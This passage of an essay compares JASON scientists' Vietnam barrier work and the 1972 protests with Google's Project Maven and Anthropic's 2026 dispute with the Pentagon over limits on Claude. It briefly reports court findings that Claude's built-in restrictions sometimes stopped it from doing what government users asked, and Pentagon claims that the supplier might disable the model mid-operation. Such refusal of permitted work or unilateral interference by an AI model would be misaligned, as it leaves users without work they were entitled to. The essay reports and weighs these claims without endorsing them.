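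Dyson's reasoning holds for his own report, which gave the military nothing to build, but not for the barrier's designers, whose work led to a weapon system. Documents that the protesters could not have seen suggest that they were largely right about the advisers' influence over the war. In 1968 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, including Goldberger and another author of S-255, reported that wider bombing of the North would achieve little. It also recommended better sensors and laser-guided bombs. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs accepted the technical recommendations and rejected the conclusions. Johnson remarked that he did not regard bombing "as a matter of science". Glaser had come to a similar view of the 1966 study: "they used us technically but didn't listen to us."

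In 1970 the Pentagon planned to close the organisation that ran the barrier programme. General John Deane, the organisation's director, told Congress in 1971 that members of its scientific advisory committee had helped to change that decision. He named six scientists, among them Lewis, Caldwell and Richard Garwin, another Jason. The organisation went on to adapt the sensors for use around the world.

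The Jasons had a better record on nuclear arms. Drell and others contributed to studies that supported the SALT arms-control agreement of 1972, and several members publicly opposed a planned missile-defence system. Cini and colleagues replied that limits on nuclear weapons had done nothing for the Vietnamese, who were being killed with almost every other kind of weapon. Both points can be true, and the Jasons' good work on nuclear arms does not settle whether they should have designed other weapons.

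Foley and Ruderman also argued, in a phrase their opponents quoted, that "military research would go on" without JASON. The occupiers answered that the Pentagon badly needed academic talent and that scientists would have leverage if they refused together. Their evidence was weak, because the congressman they quoted, who warned of "a lost generation of science skills", was worried about young researchers losing support when programmes changed hands.

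If JASON had refused to work on the barrier in 1966, the refusal might have mattered. But once the Pentagon had the design, engineers from the defence contractor MITRE joined the project with enthusiasm. One recalled that "as an engineer it is what you dream about". By 1972 a mass resignation from JASON would have embarrassed the Pentagon but would not have stopped the sensors.

The two Columbia physicists presented the 1966 study as a condemnation of the bombing. Their critics called it a "cold-blooded cost-benefit analysis" and said that the Jasons, having found the bombing ineffective, "developed something more effective". This is a fair description of the reports, which hardly mention the suffering of civilians, but it is less fair to the Jasons' motives. Goldberger told SESPA he had expected the barrier to replace the air war and drastically reduce civilian casualties. A barrier in thinly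 settled hills might well have killed fewer civilians than the bombing of the North, but the bombing continued, so civilians did not benefit.

Cini and colleagues thought the Jasons should have told the Pentagon to stop. At least one Jason came to agree. In early 1973 he anonymously told Deborah Shapley of the journal Science, "Obviously we blew it." He thought they should have turned McNamara down in 1966 and said so publicly.

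Foley and Ruderman wrote that members "work as individuals; there are no collective Jason papers", but S-255 was a collective paper. They also implied that JASON had worked on the war only in 1966, although IDA's annual reports described such work in other years. Their claim that members chose their own problems was more accurate, but McNamara had asked for the barrier study.

Secrecy made these disputes hard to settle. Jasons complained that the leaflets contained "lies and distortions", and Cini and colleagues told them to correct the errors by publishing their research, which the Jasons could not legally do. The leaflets did contain some errors. Both the Columbia group and SESPA linked a JASON report called "Explosively Produced Flechettes" to the war in Vietnam. Blankenbecler, who wrote it, told Aaserud that it was about missile defence, and that a nuclear explosion would break up heavy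 material into darts that could hit incoming warheads.

SESPA's deeper objection was to relying on private conscience at all. Its members thought it "enormously arrogant" for a few scientists to decide in secret what was best when their decisions could kill people all over the world. This seems to me the protesters' strongest argument, because nobody outside could check the Jasons' judgment or even learn that some of them had resigned. But accountability did not require the test that protesters set at Cargèse. Drell said he was willing to discuss JASON, and had done so at CERN, the European physics laboratory, but he refused "political and moral purification" as a condition of giving a physics lecture.

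### What the protests changed

The protests stopped several lectures and closed the Cargèse school early. They also led the organisers at Varenna to give up a NATO grant and forced JASON's members to defend themselves in public.

There is much less evidence that the protests changed JASON. At least three members resigned in October and November 1972, soon after the European protests, but the minutes that Aaserud described do not seem to record their reasons. One of the three, Sam Treiman, later rejoined. Ruderman said the campaign had the opposite effect: "It's impossible to resign under this kind of tactic." The clearest resignations over the war, such as Salpeter's, came before the Columbia occupation.

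In 1973 JASON's contract with IDA ended and the group moved to the Stanford Research Institute, a research contractor in California. Antiwar students had campaigned against IDA for years, so the protests may have contributed to the move, but Bridger gives no cause for it. JASON continued to write classified reports for the Pentagon. It had approached the Department of Transportation about air traffic and noise in early 1968, so its interest in civilian problems predated the protests of 1972.

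Physicists' professional bodies had also begun to change before the pickets appeared at Columbia. In 1967 Schwartz asked Physics Today, which the American Physical Society's members read, to print a letter opposing scientists' work on weapons. The journal refused, and the society then rejected his proposal to let members debate political questions. After further argument, the society set up a Forum on Physics and Society, which was active by January 1972. The forum grew out of the wider quarrel over Vietnam, and the JASON dispute became a subject of debate in both the forum and Physics Today. SESPA gained little from this, because radical critics soon had less room in the forum.

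Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

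## AI researchers and the military, 2017 to 2026

JASON outlasted the science committee that Nixon abolished, and it eventually turned to AI. In January 2017 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, drew attention to *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, a study the Jasons had written for the Pentagon. The Jasons expected AI to be part of most future defence systems and advised the Pentagon to keep funding basic research. They distinguished AI built for particular tasks from artificial general intelligence, a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals, and wrote that the partly autonomous weapons of the day were "not even a small step" towards general intelligence. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, they dismissed fears that AI posed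 an existential threat as "uninformed" at best.

The Jasons worried more about reliability. Deep neural networks, the layered programs behind the recent advances, were "almost unknowably intricate" and failed in ways that people had little intuition for, and engineers had no established way to verify them. The Jasons thought this could block military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone has to answer for mistakes. That warning has held up better than their confidence about general AI. By 2026 the Pentagon was using language models that could carry out tasks without constant direction, and the maker of one was refusing to let it run weapons because the model was not reliable enough.

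JASON nearly closed in 2019. The Pentagon's research office let JASON's contract lapse that spring, and a spokesperson told Defense News, in *Pentagon confirms it is ending the JASON advisory contract* (2019), that the department's requirements had changed. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, became a temporary sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) recounts that Congress told the Pentagon to keep consulting the group, and that the House added $3 million when the Pentagon then requested no money for it.

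JASON is still at work. In March 2026, working through MITRE, the contractor whose engineers had once worked on the barrier, it completed *Plutonium Aging*, a study that Congress had ordered. JASON found that the plutonium in American warheads was ageing slowly and that the changes did not cast doubt on present performance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) says the NNSA tried to withhold even the unclassified summary, and takes the finding as evidence against an urgent need for new plutonium cores. The finding does weaken the case for urgency, but JASON also advised the NNSA to establish the capacity to make new cores in case ageing causes trouble later.

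### Google and Project Maven

Before Project Maven began, Pentagon leaders had complained for years that the armed forces lagged far behind industry in AI, Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, wanted it to be the "spark" that spread AI through the rest of the department. Google worked on software that classified objects in drone footage, so that analysts did not have to watch all of it themselves.

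Roughly 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees signed a petition asking the company never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Hundreds of academics signed a supporting open letter organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, because they feared that such software would lead to drones that killed without a human decision. On 1 June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

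Fewer than one in twenty Google employees had signed, but they won a change in policy, which the pickets of 1972 had not. The signatories worked for the organisation they were criticising, and it had to keep recruiting people like them. The new policy lasted some years, but the protest did not stop Maven. Other contractors took over, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, later supplied the core of the targeting platform that Maven became.

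Gregory Allen, who had led a study of AI for the US intelligence agencies, objected that such withdrawals "create a great moral hazard". In *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he argued that armed forces would adopt AI as surely as they had adopted electricity. He expected this to carry ethical and technical risks, so the military would need talented researchers to help it "stay on the right side of ethical lines". Moral hazard usually means taking bigger risks because someone else will bear the losses. Allen seems to have meant that researchers who refuse to help can feel they have done right while soldiers and civilians face the risk of worse systems.

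Allen's argument assumes that the work will go ahead without the people who refuse, and that the experts who stay can change how an armed force behaves. Maven's survival supports the first assumption, but JASON's record in Vietnam counts against the second, since officials used the Jasons' devices and ignored their advice about the bombing. Allen could reply that bombing policy is political, whereas officers have every reason to listen when an engineer warns that a weapon is unreliable. A dispute in 2026 tested that reply.

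### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, had done roughly what Allen recommended. Vincent (2026), of the defence news site DefenseScoop, describes Claude as the first leading AI model to run on classified government networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

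In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI had enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said he had "many other vendors" who would never hold a veto over his department.

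Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and soon designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

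OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff that reached the press. Amodei ran a direct competitor, so he was not a neutral judge. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google took a contract for classified military work in 2026 despite a protest letter from its staff. Perhaps the letter had less effect than the 2018 petition because Google had already dropped its pledge on weapons, and because its managers had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

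Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, set out its case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" and that it had asked for an approval role in military decisions. He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. The operation was reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

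Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the Pentagon's argument in more general terms. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

Two courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with the ban on contractors. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a deployed copy of Claude, and concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law that required no bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever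 it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

The majority's concern about new versions was reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. Government lawyers conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust this particular company.

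On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials backed the request a week later. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Meanwhile, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. A win for Anthropic would not restore the two limits, because even Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

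### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon had barely begun to phase out Claude. The Maven system reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause is still disputed. US officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on and too much trust in AI. Palantir reportedly said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but it is unclear what part, if any, the model played in the strike. Even if an officer approved the target, that is a weak safeguard when the officer has little time and the same outdated information as the machine.

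### What writers take from JASON

Some writers present JASON as a model for expert advice. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* praises the Jasons for acting as disciplined technical advisers and leaving decisions to politicians, and credits this restraint with getting officials to accept unwelcome advice. This was only partly true in Vietnam, where McNamara accepted the barrier and came to share the Jasons' doubts about the bombing, but Johnson kept bombing for two more years. The essay's more cautious lesson, that "technical solutions cannot solve political problems", fits the record better.

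The Federation of American Scientists makes the narrower claim that an administration cannot fill JASON with political allies because the group chooses its own members, though this does not guarantee that it will be right or effective. The plutonium study is a good example of this independence, because the Jasons gave the NNSA a finding that the agency did not want to publish. But giving independent advice about ageing warheads is different from designing a weapon, so a researcher deciding whether to build something for an army will learn more from the McNamara Line.

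Allen's position was close to that of the Jasons who stayed, but he drew a comparison with electricity rather than Vietnam. His argument therefore gets no support from JASON's reputation and is not refuted by JASON's failures alone.

### How closely the cases match

The public did not know in 1966 that the barrier study existed, and learned of JASON's part only through a leak five years later. By contrast, Anthropic's lawsuit put its emails with the Pentagon and the disputed contract terms on the public record within months. But how armed forces use AI models remains secret, sometimes even from the people who make them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot read the military's requests to Claude, so its staff may know less about how their work is used than did the Jasons who stayed on to advise the barrier's builders.

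Individual Jasons were more independent of the Pentagon than most AI researchers are of their employers. They had university posts to return to, although according to Palladium many academic physicists more than doubled their salaries with summer consulting. An engineer who objects to a company's contract may have to give up a career there. JASON itself, however, depends on government money, and one Pentagon office nearly closed it in 2019. Anthropic had private customers, which helped it to refuse, but the government could threaten that business too. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, but Anthropic, unusually, was arguing that its product was not good enough, while the government wanted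 it anyway.

The cases differ most over control. The Jasons owned nothing and attached no conditions to their design, so they had no claim on it once McNamara had the report. Anthropic could write limits into a contract and refuse to sign one without them. Those limits were only promises, because the company had no technical means to enforce them, but training gave it some influence over what Claude would refuse to do. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin traced one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. The Pentagon treated this influence as a danger, and the court's majority wrote that the President and the Secretary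 "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

In both cases the experts were hardest to replace while the customer still needed something from them. For the Jasons that period lasted a few weeks in 1966, until they handed over a design that other engineers could build. An AI company's leverage lasts longer because its customers will want the next version. Hegseth and Michael both seem to have known this. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company to say "we are very close here" on a contract. By April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

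The Pentagon had another supplier within hours of its break with Anthropic. The occupiers at Columbia had argued in 1972 that scientists would have leverage if they refused together. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 each refused alone, and the work went elsewhere. This is consistent with the occupiers' claim but does not prove it, because the leading AI companies have not yet refused the same use at the same time.

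The Pentagon can test an AI model before relying on it. Its evaluators and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it for operations. The Jasons had no such test of the whole barrier and had only calculations that assumed the enemy would not adapt. Passing a test is still limited evidence of how a weapon will perform in combat, for the reasons the Jasons gave in 2017.

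It is much harder to check what happens in the war itself. The Air Force counted trucks in Laos because it could not measure the effect on the fighting in the South. A figure of 1,000 targets in a day has the same weakness, because it measures how fast an army strikes, not whether it hits the right targets. CIA analysts could at least examine the truck claims and lower them. A similar check on Minab would require the Pentagon's records of what Maven recommended, how old its information was and what the officers who approved the strike had seen.
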